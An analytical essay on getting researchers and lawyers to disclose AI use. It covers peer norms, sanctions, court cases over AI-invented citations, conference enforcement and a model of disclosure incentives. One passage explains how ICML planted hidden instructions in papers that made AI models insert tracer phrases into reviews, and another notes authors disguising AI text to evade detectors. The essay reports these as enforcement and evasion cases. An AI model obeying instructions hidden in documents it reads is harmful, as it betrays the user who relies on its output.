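A laboratory or newsroom could copy most of the Dutch package with little effort. The head of a research group could use one meeting to agree on which AI uses the group will disclose, ask everyone to raise it when a colleague's draft lacks a disclosure statement, and include a statement in her next paper. Speaking up should be easier than on a ward, because a co-author can do so weeks before submission, while a nurse has to do it in front of the patient.

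### Copying colleagues

Much of the case for leading by example rests on an observational study at a Chicago hospital, *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene* (Lankford, Zembower and colleagues, 2003). The researchers followed staff into patients' rooms before and after the hospital moved to a new building. The new building had more sinks, but hand hygiene compliance after contact with patients or contaminated surfaces fell from 53% to 23%.

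The behaviour of other people in the room seemed to strongly affect whether staff washed their hands. When a higher-ranking colleague had not washed, staff washed on 12 of 89 opportunities (13%), compared with 39% of all other opportunities. The table compares the odds of washing with the odds for staff who entered a room alone, after adjusting for other differences.

| Who else was in the room | Odds ratio | Plausible range |
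|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranking colleague who did not wash | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Colleague of the same rank who did not wash | 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Higher-ranking colleague who washed | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Colleague of the same rank who washed | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.3 |

Compliance was much lower when staff entered a room with someone who skipped hand hygiene. Entering with someone who cleaned their hands was not clearly better than entering alone. But staff were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the difference may not come from imitation. A team rushing into a room in an emergency, for example, may skip hand hygiene because everyone is in a hurry.

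*Understanding Hand Hygiene Behavior in a Public Hospital in Benin* reports that some interviewees seemed to pick up poor habits from the physicians they saw at work. *Infection control at an urban hospital in Manila, Philippines* reports that, according to staff, older consulting physicians complied least and senior physicians set "an example" for everyone else.

Peer influence looks weaker in surveys. In *Adherence to basic hygiene routines in an infectious disease setting*, 59% of 69 staff completely disagreed that they adjusted their own hand hygiene to their colleagues', though they may do so without noticing. In *Using the theory of planned behavior to identify predictors of handwashing*, a survey of Iranian healthcare workers, pressure from nurses had an odds ratio of only 1.1 for washing before clean contact. Washing in similar situations outside the hospital had an odds ratio of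 2.1, which suggests that habit matters too. The two ratios may rest on different scales, so they don't show that habit is the stronger influence. *How a smiley protects health* summarises earlier studies, only some of which found that staff's beliefs about other people's opinions predicted hand hygiene.

People may also behave better around others because they feel watched. Cameras in Kenyan primary schools recorded pupils cleaning their hands after 48% of toilet visits when alone and 71% when other pupils were nearby, according to *Video Surveillance Captures Student Hand Hygiene Behavior*. The researchers estimated a much smaller effect than this raw difference, a relative increase of 14%. Neither figure separates pupils who copied a classmate from those who didn't want to be seen skipping it.

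Senior people may be harder to influence than junior staff. In a Finnish survey of intensive care staff, *Infection prevention knowledge and perceptions*, nurses cared more than physicians about what others thought of their hand hygiene. If professors and law firm partners also care less than their juniors about others' opinions, an appeal from junior colleagues may have little effect, and the request to disclose AI-generated text should come from someone they answer to.

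### Appealing to the people the duty protects

Institutions can also influence norms through the reasons they give for a duty. Grant and Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, compared two signs for staff. One said that hand hygiene "prevents you from catching diseases", and the other replaced "you" with "patients".

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital a sign about patients, a sign about the staff themselves, or a neutral sign reading "Gel in, wash out". A cleaning team weighed the contents at the start and end of a two-week period. Staff used 54% of the contents with the sign about patients, up from 37% in an earlier two-week period. Use went from 35% to 34% with the sign about themselves, and from 38% to 40% with the neutral sign.

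Nine months later, the researchers put up the signs in eight other units and had nurses covertly observe the staff. Compliance rose from 80.7% to 89.2% in the four units with the sign about patients and stayed at 80% in the four with the sign about the staff's own health. With the sign about patients, physicians improved most, from 72% to 93%, but physicians also improved with the other sign, from 73% to 88%. Each physician percentage comes from fewer than 30 opportunities to clean their hands, so the wording may not explain the change among physicians.

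Grant and Hofmann argue that health professionals overestimate their own immunity, so warnings about their own health don't persuade them. Staff may instead already clean their hands to protect themselves, in which case a reminder adds nothing. One surgeon in Benin said he washed mostly to protect himself and his family. In Chicago, staff washed on 36% of opportunities after contact but only 8.5% before it, although washing beforehand is what protects the next patient. Both explanations are reasons to prefer a sign about patients, but neither is evidence that its effect would last. Each experiment ran for only two weeks after the signs went up, and staff may stop noticing a sign they pass every day.

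The corresponding message for authors would emphasize the benefit to readers ("Your statement helps reviewers know what to check") rather than to the author ("Your statement protects you from accusations"). Academics already think of disclosure in both ways. When Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked them to sketch a disclosure form, some treated it as protection for the author and others as a chance to explain how they had done the research.

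The hospital result may not apply to disclosure, because an author who responds to a message about readers risks losing trust, whereas a nurse loses nothing by responding to a sign about patients. An appeal to self-interest could work better for disclosure than for hand hygiene, since writers lose more trust when they are exposed than when they disclose. A journal could randomly assign authors to see either the message about readers or the one about self-interest above its question about AI, then compare the answers.

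### What researchers accept and what they think others accept

For disclosure, the injunctive norm depends partly on whether colleagues approve of using AI at all. *Nature*'s 2025 survey also asked researchers which uses they find acceptable. According to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?*, 90% accepted AI for editing or translation and 65% accepted it for writing all or part of a paper. About a third considered such writing unethical, and only 8% said they had used AI to write a paper. The Faculty Lounge's *Is It Okay For AI To Write Science Papers?* (2025) quotes *Nature*'s description of researchers as "sharply divided", but reports quite a bit of agreement on some uses.

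Opinions of AI use depend heavily on the task. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites survey results in which over 60% of researchers rejected having AI write a first peer review, while 57% accepted its help in answering a reviewer's questions about a manuscript. Opinions also depend on the community. In a 2026 survey at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most respondents considered it unacceptable to have AI draft paragraphs from notes, though only 12% of those invited replied, and many respondents were students.

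Majority approval may not reassure an author, because a few people decide what happens to her paper. Suppose an editor and two reviewers are a random sample of researchers, a third of whom consider AI writing unethical. The chance that at least one of the three disapproves is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. For AI editing, which a tenth don't accept, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. An author who fears a hostile reader is therefore fairly realistic about AI writing but probably too pessimistic about AI editing. Telling authors that 90% of their colleagues accept AI editing might persuade some of them to disclose it.

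Much less is known about how often professionals think their colleagues disclose. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists the prevalence of disclosure as a possible influence, since writers who see others disclose may do so too. Some academics in the study by Ahmetoglu and colleagues already adjust their disclosure statements to what they think a particular journal or conference expects. One said they would "keep it high level" because of how readers might react.

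Norms can also make people hide doubts about AI. A lecturer told Wei et al. that they would not share a failed experiment with AI because their colleagues "are in love with AI and won't hear anything bad against it." Encouraging AI use in a workplace may therefore increase disclosure without necessarily making it more candid.

### Whether senior people disclose

Institutions often ask junior people to disclose AI use without asking the same of senior staff. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Policy Does Not Apply to the Person Who Wrote It*, looked for the AI policies of all 163 British institutions that can award degrees and found 96, none with an explicit request that staff be open about using AI to grade work or give feedback. The search covered policies rather than staff behavior, so some instructors may tell their students anyway.

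In an August 2026 report on AI in education, a committee at MIT (2026) strongly recommends that instructors who present substantially AI-generated material, or who use AI for grading or feedback, tell students how and why they use it. Students had told the committee they noticed instructors using AI for slides and grading while restricting students' use of it, which they saw as a double standard. The committee also wants every thesis to include a statement on AI use.

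An MIT committee would rather have students see misuse of AI as a breach of "shared peer norms and community values" than of a bureaucratic rule. MIT's president, Kornbluth (2026), in *AI and education*, likewise called cultural change by far the most important part of the work. The committee advises against relying on AI text detectors. It worries about false alarms, including for neurodivergent students, and expects students to respond with software that disguises AI text. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence.

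The committee followed its own advice. It disclosed that it had written the report without AI-generated text, but had used ChatGPT to find repetition in early drafts and a coding tool to make some of the graphs and statistical summaries.

Nobody has yet shown that these recommendations increase disclosure. *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026) offers some support. It found that students taking courses in academic English felt disclosing AI use was less risky when their instructors openly discussed AI as a legitimate tool. But expectations varied between instructors, and students who say they intend to disclose may not do so.

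The Chicago study suggests a more modest reason to ask senior people to disclose first. Their good example may not achieve much by itself, but an instructor who visibly uses AI without disclosing it sets a bad example. Senior people also have less to lose if disclosure makes others trust them less. In the experiment with video game music, disclosure damaged even a famous composer's reputation, but a tenured professor is unlikely to lose her job over it, whereas a doctoral student may worry that it will hurt her chances of being hired.

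The most senior people may have the least to disclose. Academica notes that early-career researchers lead the way in experimenting with AI. A professor who doesn't use it can still say so in her papers, tell her group that she expects them to disclose their use, and avoid jokes about people who need a chatbot.

### How one person can change a group

A small change in one person's willingness to disclose can sometimes change how a whole group behaves. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person acts once a certain number of others have acted. That number is the person's threshold. Suppose ten colleagues all use AI in their papers and can see one another's disclosures. One has a threshold of 0, so she discloses even if nobody else does. The table shows three versions of the group.

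| Version | Thresholds of the ten colleagues | Number who end up disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| One colleague's threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| The most reluctant colleague discloses unconditionally | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

In the original group of ten, one person discloses and the other nine wait until at least two people have disclosed, so nobody follows her. If one colleague needs to see only one disclosure instead of two, she becomes the second to disclose. The colleague who needs to see two then becomes the third, and so on until all ten disclose. The average number of disclosures people need to see falls only from 4.6 to 4.5, so a survey of attitudes would probably not detect the change.

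Suppose that in the last version the colleague with a threshold of 9 is the head of the department, and she decides to disclose in every paper. Two people are now disclosing, so both colleagues with a threshold of 2 join in, and the rest follow. This calculation counts her as only one colleague. If the others give her example extra weight, she could start the same process in a more reluctant group.

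Leading by example can also fail to persuade anyone. If nine of the ten colleagues each waited for five others to disclose, one extra volunteer would bring the number disclosing to two, and the other eight would stay silent. An outsider who saw one person in ten disclosing could not tell this group from the original one. A group can also stop disclosing. In the version with thresholds from 0 to 9, if the colleague who always disclosed leaves, the most reluctant of the remaining nine sees only eight others disclosing and stops. The next most reluctant then stops, and so on until nobody discloses. People who had made disclosure a habit would be less likely to stop.

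### What colleagues can see

The main objection to relying on norms is that colleagues can see whether someone cleans their hands but not whether they use AI. A nurse in Chicago could watch a physician walk past the sink, but a scientist who reads a paper with no statement about AI doesn't know whether the author hid something or had nothing to disclose. Colleagues' example is therefore likely to influence disclosure less than it influences hand hygiene.

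Hand cleaning lasts half a minute and is visible only to people in the room, while a published disclosure statement stays in the paper under the author's name, where thousands of people may read it. It also gives other authors wording to copy. A professor's statement could be especially useful if it explains how she checked the AI's output. *When disclosure rules are not enough* discusses an experiment suggesting that readers may judge authors harshly when they learn only that AI was involved.

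Disclosure statements can influence other authors only if they see them. Authors who disclose AI use to the editors but not to readers set no example, and few people read the acknowledgements. A journal could put the statement near the start of each paper. It should be careful about publicising its disclosure rate, because complaining that only one author in a hundred discloses also gives authors the impression that silence is normal. Publishing several good statements by respected authors would avoid that problem.

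Co-authors often know about each other's AI use because they exchange drafts and discuss how they did the work. They may therefore know when a senior author falsely states on the submission form that no AI was used. A doctoral student who sees this learns more about the real norm than she would from the journal's instructions.

Co-authors may also discourage disclosure without meaning to. In *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, sole authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size, although disclosing should be easier in a team, where readers can't tell which member used AI. One reluctant co-author may be enough to keep a statement out, or each may assume that someone else will write it. The researchers warn that most of their information on disclosure comes from about four sources, and they can't tell how many of the teams that disclosed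 nothing had used AI. A team could still avoid both problems by agreeing at the start of a project what it will disclose and who will write the statement.

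## Sanctions and accountability

A research group can agree on what to disclose, but a member who ignores the agreement usually faces no formal consequences. Courts, journals and employers can impose some. They first have to decide which of four acts to punish:

- using AI where a rule forbids it;
- staying silent about AI use that a rule requires people to disclose;
- falsely denying AI use;
- submitting a text with errors, such as citations of court cases that don't exist.

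A lawyer could commit all four in a single brief. Most known penalties are for errors, probably because errors are the easiest to prove. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, whereas proving that a lawyer hid her use of AI takes evidence of how she worked. But a penalty for errors mainly gives her a reason to check her citations, and if they are all correct, she has little to fear from not disclosing that she used AI.

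### Blaming the system or the individual

Many patient safety experts favour a "no blame" approach, because most medical errors come from well-meaning people in badly designed systems. They disagree about whether it should cover skipped hand hygiene. Goldmann (2006), in *System Failure versus Personal Accountability*, held hospitals partly responsible, because many did not make sure caregivers knew how much alcohol to apply, how long to rub their hands or which areas of skin to cover.

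*Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) proposes penalties for staff who repeatedly ignore an established safety practice, mostly suspension of their right to treat patients. For example, someone who persistently skipped hand hygiene would have to retrain and would lose a week's privileges and pay. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), Wachter complains that compliance at most hospitals was between 30% and 70%, yet the hospitals always told him they were trying to fix the system. He still considered "no blame" the right response to innocent slips, according to MDedge's *More accountability needed to improve patient safety*. He also wanted hospitals to enforce the rules equally on nurses and chief surgeons (Today's Hospitalist's *Is it time to put no blame in the corner*).

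*In the Literature* (2011) contrasts these proposals with the surgeon Atul Gawande's, which would hold the whole team accountable. Health professionals may accept team accountability more readily, but it also penalizes members who complied.

A low compliance rate doesn't by itself show who is at fault. If every nurse on a ward cleans her hands about half the time, the ward probably has a problem that affects everyone. Penalties for individuals make more sense when, under the same conditions, half the nurses nearly always comply and the rest almost never do.

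Many journals have not yet done enough to justify punishing authors who don't disclose AI use. A journal that requires authors to disclose "any use" of AI, but never explains whether a built-in grammar checker counts, is like a hospital that hasn't trained its staff in hand hygiene. The journal should fix its rule and its disclosure form before it punishes anyone.

### Hospital programmes with rewards and penalties

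Hospitals that hold staff accountable usually introduce rewards, feedback and training at the same time. *Effectiveness of a Ward level target accountability strategy for hand hygiene* (Pada, Chee and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme in Singapore that set each ward a target of its average compliance over the previous six months plus 10%. The wards that improved most over the year received rewards, and wards that missed their targets faced a response that escalated after one, two and three months.

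This kind of target accounts for each ward's starting point, but a ward that already complied 92% of the time would need to exceed 100% unless the hospital capped the target. The design also can't separate the effect of the escalation from that of the targets and rewards.

Talbot and colleagues (2013) reported a sustained improvement in hand hygiene compliance at Vanderbilt University Medical Center after it combined shared accountability, financial incentives and goals set by its leaders. They compared compliance over time without randomly assigning the incentives, so it is unclear whether the incentives caused the improvement.

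The Mater Dei Hospital in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, made hand hygiene part of its staff profit-sharing scheme. Patients monitored the staff, and trained nurses checked a sample of the results. According to *WHO multimodal strategy for improving hand hygiene*, compliance rose from 75% in January 2012 to 83% in December 2014, which was that year's target. Over the same three years, annual use of hand rub rose from 18.2 to 44.4 litres per 1,000 patient-days. An 8-point rise in compliance can't explain that much extra hand rub, so staff may have used more each time, or the patients may have overestimated compliance at the start. The hospital also gave its leaders monthly feedback, and there was no comparison group, so the effect of profit-sharing is unclear.

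Other hospitals have used milder measures. *Sustaining compliance with hand hygiene when resources are low* reports compliance above 90% for 20 months after a hospital added goal setting to WHO's programme and put its own physicians in charge of monitoring. *Take 5* (Kung, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) describes an American veterans' hospital where staff earn points towards stickers, a premium parking spot or lunch with the hospital's leaders.

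Fear can also raise compliance, but the effect may not last. Ling, How and colleagues (2011) report in *Creativity in hand hygiene program* that fear led healthcare workers to clean their hands much more during the SARS epidemic, but that they did not keep it up afterwards. These workers feared a disease rather than a penalty, but fear of punishment might fade in a similar way if staff rarely saw anyone punished.

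None of these hospitals isolated the effect of a penalty. To do that, a hospital would have to run the same programme on all its wards and add the penalty on a random half of them.

### What courts punish

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first such case to attract wide attention, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited seven nonexistent cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two of them had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court.

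Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number at about 712 worldwide in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By October 2026 the number had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. Of these, 587 involved American lawyers: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, 361 in 2026 up to October, and one undated. At that pace, the 2026 total for American lawyers would be more than twice that of 2025.

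Of the 587 American decisions listed, 116 included a professional sanction. The median dollar amount was $3,000 among the 158 with an amount above $1, which could be a fine or an award of legal fees.

Sanctions haven't stopped lawyers from filing invented citations, but the database's counts can't show how many more there would have been without sanctions, because lawyers' use of AI has probably grown and judges have learned to look for invented cases. The database also leaves out lawyers who used AI without making such errors, so it can't show whether more of them now disclose it, and nobody seems to have measured that.

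In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, distinguished between AI use, errors and false denial. An immigration lawyer had filed a brief that cited two nonexistent cases, and he later called the citations typographical errors. At the hearing, his colleague said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that AI use was "possible". An unlicensed employee had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited.

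The judges fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before the court for six months, mainly because of their repeated lack of candour. They did not punish the use of AI, and wrote that it generally doesn't matter whether an invented case comes from a machine or from the lawyer's own mind. The penalty might have been lighter if the lawyers had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

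In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a lawyer's brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500, and Chief Judge Elrod wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

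A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third had been more candid and taken responsibility for the citation errors, but he had also received the filing at the last minute, so he may have been less at fault.

Trying to cover up the errors can lead to severe penalties. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with the largest total in Vaquill's count ($110,204), lawyers deleted fake citations but kept the legal claims those citations had supported, which the court called a coverup. A Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. The lawyer had discovered invented cases before a hearing, told nobody and then blamed an intern.

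These decisions give lawyers a good reason to admit AI use once someone finds an error, but much less reason to disclose it in advance if they check their citations.

The Ninth Circuit also ordered every lawyer at the firm to state in all filings for two years, under penalty of perjury, whether they had used AI. The order should produce disclosures from one firm, but using disclosure as a penalty could make other lawyers' voluntary disclosures look like a sign of past misconduct.

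### What journals and conferences punish

Journals can correct or retract a paper after publication. In 2023 the publisher of the journal *Physica Scripta* decided to retract a paper after a reader noticed "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, in the text. The authors confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript, and the publisher objected that they had not declared it. The retraction penalized them for not disclosing, but detection depended on a careless mistake that any author could easily avoid. One retraction also can't show whether other authors began to disclose more.

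The machine learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any AI use in submissions for 2026 and warned that it could reject papers that broke the rule. In November 2025, it announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. Because detectors can be wrong, it would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

ICLR (2026) reported that it enforced its AI policies largely by looking for AI-generated reviews and invented references. At least three people checked each paper with a suspicious reference, and authors could appeal.

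In practice, ICLR mostly punished authors for errors. Mohapatra and Pruthi counted about 7,000 submissions with no disclosure, although many of these may not have involved AI. ICLR rejected only 779 submissions for all procedural and content violations combined. It gives no disclosure rate from before the rule, so it is unclear whether the threat of rejection affected disclosure.

ICML, another machine learning conference, punished the use of AI itself. It assigned some reviewers, with their agreement, to a policy that banned AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers used AI anyway, in 795 reviews.

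ICML's organisers caught reviewers who broke its ban on AI use by hiding an instruction in each paper that told AI models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. ICML then rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that papers could be rejected for this, so the threat did not deter everyone. The organisers did not measure disclosure, and a reviewer under the ban could not have disclosed AI use without admitting a violation.

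NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, combined penalties for using AI, failing to disclose it and denying its use. In 2026, people submitting position papers, which argue for a point of view, had to write the papers themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes, and state how they had used it. NeurIPS (2026) then ran the detector Pangram on 969 submissions. The score in the table is the percentage of passages that Pangram flagged as AI-generated.

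| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | Another rejected paper, or several papers by a single author | Rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | Author denied AI use or did not declare any | Rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejection unless the authors proved that they had followed the policy | 123 |

The organisers normally allowed no appeal in the first three groups. They based the thresholds partly on what authors had already declared, so the thresholds could not have influenced those declarations. Testing whether authors respond to the thresholds would require data from a later conference.

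### Whether punishment makes people hide AI use

One objection to sanctions is that they backfire. The higher the penalty for using AI, the more an author loses by admitting it, so she hides it more carefully. Whether this happens depends on whether the institution punishes using AI or failing to disclose it.

Suppose an author loses 10 points of reputation if she discloses AI use, and 15 if she stays silent and is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, she loses an average of 0.75 points by staying silent. The table shows what happens if the journal adds a penalty worth 40 points.

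| Journal's policy | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 0.75 |
| Penalty for any AI use | 50 | 2.75 |
| Penalty only for hiding AI use | 10 | 2.75 |

Penalizing any AI use makes silence much more attractive, because the author is certain to be penalized if she discloses but has only a 5% chance of being penalized if she doesn't. A penalty for hiding AI use makes silence slightly less attractive, but not enough to change her decision in this example. How large that penalty would need to be depends heavily on the chance of exposure.

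The chance of detection may fall once penalties are in place, because people learn how to avoid it. Staiman describes growing demand for removing the signs of AI, which suggests that some authors already try to avoid detection. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could easily get around their hidden instructions, which had been public for almost the entire review period.

The NeurIPS figures offer a limited test of whether a ban reduces AI use. From 2025 to 2026, when the position paper track introduced its ban, the share of papers with a score of at least 50% rose from 28.5% to 70.5%. In samples from the data sets and evaluation track, which did not have this ban, the share rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. The increases were 42 and 38 percentage points, so the ban didn't visibly restrain AI writing. But the tracks attract different kinds of papers, and authors who successfully hid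 their AI use would have lowered these scores.

*Lnu v. Blanche* shows how a ban can contribute to a false denial. The lawyers' firm prohibited AI, and they cited this policy to explain why they had not suspected its use. The judges didn't accept the excuse, but an employee who had broken the ban would have had good reason not to tell the lawyers who signed the brief.

Authors can also respond to a rule by disclosing as little as possible. *AI Disclosure Without Accountability* (2026) examined 80 articles from journals with disclosure policies and found a disclosure in 14. Eight of these were vague acknowledgements that gave no details of the tools or what they had contributed. A journal that punishes authors for omitting a statement but never checks the statements it receives could get more acknowledgements like these.

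None of this evidence compares how often people disclosed AI use with and without a penalty, so the argument that penalties backfire is plausible but largely untested. It applies much more strongly to penalties for using AI than for hiding it.

### Protecting people who disclose

An institution can make disclosure safer by protecting people who disclose permitted AI use and punishing those who falsely deny it. A journal could respond differently depending on when the author tells the truth:

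- If she discloses permitted AI use at submission, it does not count against her manuscript.
- If she adds a missing disclosure before anyone asks, the journal corrects the record without a penalty.
- If she admits the use only when an editor asks, she receives a warning.
- If she knowingly denies it and the records show otherwise, the journal rejects or retracts the paper.

Protection for disclosing AI use should not extend to errors. An author who discloses that AI compiled her references is still responsible for any that are invented. Otherwise, authors could use disclosure as an excuse for not checking their work.

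The NeurIPS thresholds already protect some people who disclose, but only for uses that the institution allows. An author with a score of 60% kept her paper if she had declared copy-editing, but lost it if she had denied using AI. An author who declared that AI had drafted the paper would have admitted to breaking the ban.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to have a section on AI use. The suggested wording lists both the tasks for which the authors used AI and those for which they didn't. An author who follows this wording can't hide her AI use without writing something false, which is easier to justify punishing than an omission. ICLR can reject a paper for falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation introduced by AI, but not for using AI. An explicit penalty for a knowingly false section would make the policy stronger.

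Some false denials are honest mistakes, as when an author doesn't know that a co-author used AI. The Ninth Circuit judges faulted the lawyer at the hearing for claiming a certainty he could not have had, and wrote that candour includes admitting uncertainty. A journal could apply the same standard in such cases by accepting "I don't know" from an author and then asking her co-authors.

Even a credible promise not to penalize disclosure covers only the institution that makes it. A journal can stop its editors from rejecting a paper because of a disclosure, but it can't stop readers from trusting the author less. It would also have to keep its promise when a reviewer complained, since authors would soon hear about any exceptions.

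### Wrongful accusations and who bears them

The NeurIPS policy was meant to encourage honesty, but it made it safer for authors who had used no AI to say that they had. If such an author truthfully reported no AI use and the detector wrongly gave her paper a score of 60%, she lost the paper and normally could not appeal. She would have kept it if she had falsely claimed to have used AI for copy-editing. The risk for each author was probably small, because none of the 159 papers that NeurIPS tested from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or more.

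NeurIPS asked authors who had to prove that they had followed the policy for a version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits. This was easy for someone who had written in an online document that saves every change, but much harder for someone who had overwritten a single file. The organisers argue that authors who use AI extensively should be responsible for documenting it, rather than the research community. That is reasonable if authors know in advance which records to keep. If they don't, the journal or conference should accept other evidence, particularly from non-native writers, whom some detectors have been more likely to flag wrongly.

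ICML was much less likely to accuse an innocent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one wrongful flag at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every case. But the penalty could fall on innocent co-authors, because the conference rejected whole papers. For example, a doctoral student could lose a publication because her co-author had used AI to review someone else's work.

Clients can suffer in the same way. A New York judge ended a case as a sanction after a lawyer filed false AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. The payment falls on the person responsible and compensates those who did the checking, but ending the case can also hurt a client who knew nothing about the false citations.

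Journals could likewise penalize individual authors. If one author knowingly gave a false answer about using AI, the journal could bar her from submitting for a year and publish a corrected statement, but keep the paper if its results were sound. Her co-authors would then have less to lose by reporting the false answer.

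## Which combination could keep disclosure stable

Sanctions, reminders and good examples can all raise disclosure while an institution is paying attention to it. Disclosure is stable if it persists after that attention fades, because each person still does better by disclosing than by staying silent. Suppose one journal emails every author about AI for a year, and compliance reaches 60% but drops to 15% when the emails stop. Suppose another journal has a clear form and checks a few manuscripts every year, and compliance stays at 35%. Only the second journal has stable disclosure, although the first had a higher rate during its campaign.

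Stable disclosure may still need supervision. Disclosing may be in authors' interest only because the journal checks some manuscripts. This can last if checking is a routine part of someone's job, but probably not if it depends on one enthusiastic editor.

### A model of the decision to disclose

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this decision for people who publish on platforms such as YouTube. Each person can work without AI, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it. The model has five main quantities:

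- v is the value of the AI-assisted work to its audience, where the same work without AI is worth 1;
- b is the probability that the platform detects concealed AI use;
- p is the penalty for concealing it;
- f is the share of the value that the audience still sees in the work when it knows about the AI;
- k is a further factor that reduces the value if the platform exposes someone who concealed AI use.

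A person who discloses gets fv. A person who conceals gets the full value v if nobody notices, and fkv − p if the platform does. On average, concealing is therefore worth b(fkv − p) + (1 − b)v. The platform's commission and the cost of producing the work affect both choices equally. Leaving aside the option of working without AI, a person does better by disclosing if

f ≥ [(1 − b)v − bp] / [v(1 − bk)]

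Suppose v = 1, b = 0.6 and k = 0.8, and disclosing to her audience leaves a writer with 60% of the value. Without a penalty, disclosing is worth 0.60 to her and concealing 0.69, so she conceals. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the value of concealing to 0.51, so she discloses.

With the same figures, the threshold for f is 0.77 without a penalty and 0.42 with a penalty of 0.3. Wu and colleagues spread f evenly between 0 and 1, so 23% of AI users would disclose without a penalty, 58% with a penalty of 0.3, and all of them with a penalty of 0.67.

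If the chance of detection is only 10%, the penalty must be nine times the value of the work to make everyone disclose. That detection rate is outside the model's range, since Wu and colleagues assume that detection is right more than half the time. But a journal that requires proof, not just a detector's flag, may well catch only one in ten undisclosed uses.

The penalty of 9 would be enough to make disclosure the better choice even for someone whose audience rejects all AI-assisted work. A smaller penalty should be enough for most people. The table shows the penalty that makes disclosing the better choice when v = 1 and k = 0.8.

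| Share of value kept after disclosure | Penalty needed at a 5% chance of exposure | At 10% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.40 | 4.40 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 3.64 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0 |

When exposure is unlikely, the penalty needed depends heavily on how much people lose by disclosing. At a 10% chance of exposure, reducing that loss from 20% to 5% of the work's value cuts the penalty needed from 1.64 to 0.26.

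If a journal retracts the paper of any author it exposes, and she loses the paper's whole value but nothing else, concealing is worth (1 − b)v on average. She then does at least as well by disclosing if b, the chance of exposure, is at least 1 − f, the share of value she would lose by disclosing. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosure lowered trust in professors, firms and designers by 16% to 20%. If the value of their work fell by the same proportion, which is only a rough guess, the chance of exposure would have to be about one in five.

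### What changes the threshold

In the case with a penalty of 0.3, the threshold is 0.42. Raising the chance of detection from 60% to 70% lowers the threshold to 0.20, and raising the penalty to 0.5 instead lowers it to 0.19. If exposure does more damage to a person's reputation, so that k falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.31. Protecting people who disclose raises f, which puts more people above the threshold without changing it.

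Better AI makes disclosure less attractive. If the work becomes twice as valuable and the penalty stays at 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.42 to 0.60, because the penalty is small compared with what people gain by concealing. A fixed fine weakens as AI improves, even if the detector remains as accurate. Losing the paper is a more durable penalty because the loss grows with the paper's value.

Wu and colleagues assume that the platform clears human work after an appeal, without burdening anyone. This matters because their detector is equally accurate for human and AI-assisted work. At 60% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 400 of 1,000 works that people wrote without AI. Real detectors can have far lower false alarm rates, but a real appeal takes time, requires evidence and may leave some suspicion. If these burdens are heavy enough, an honest author may do better by falsely claiming to have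 used AI, as some could have done under the NeurIPS policy.

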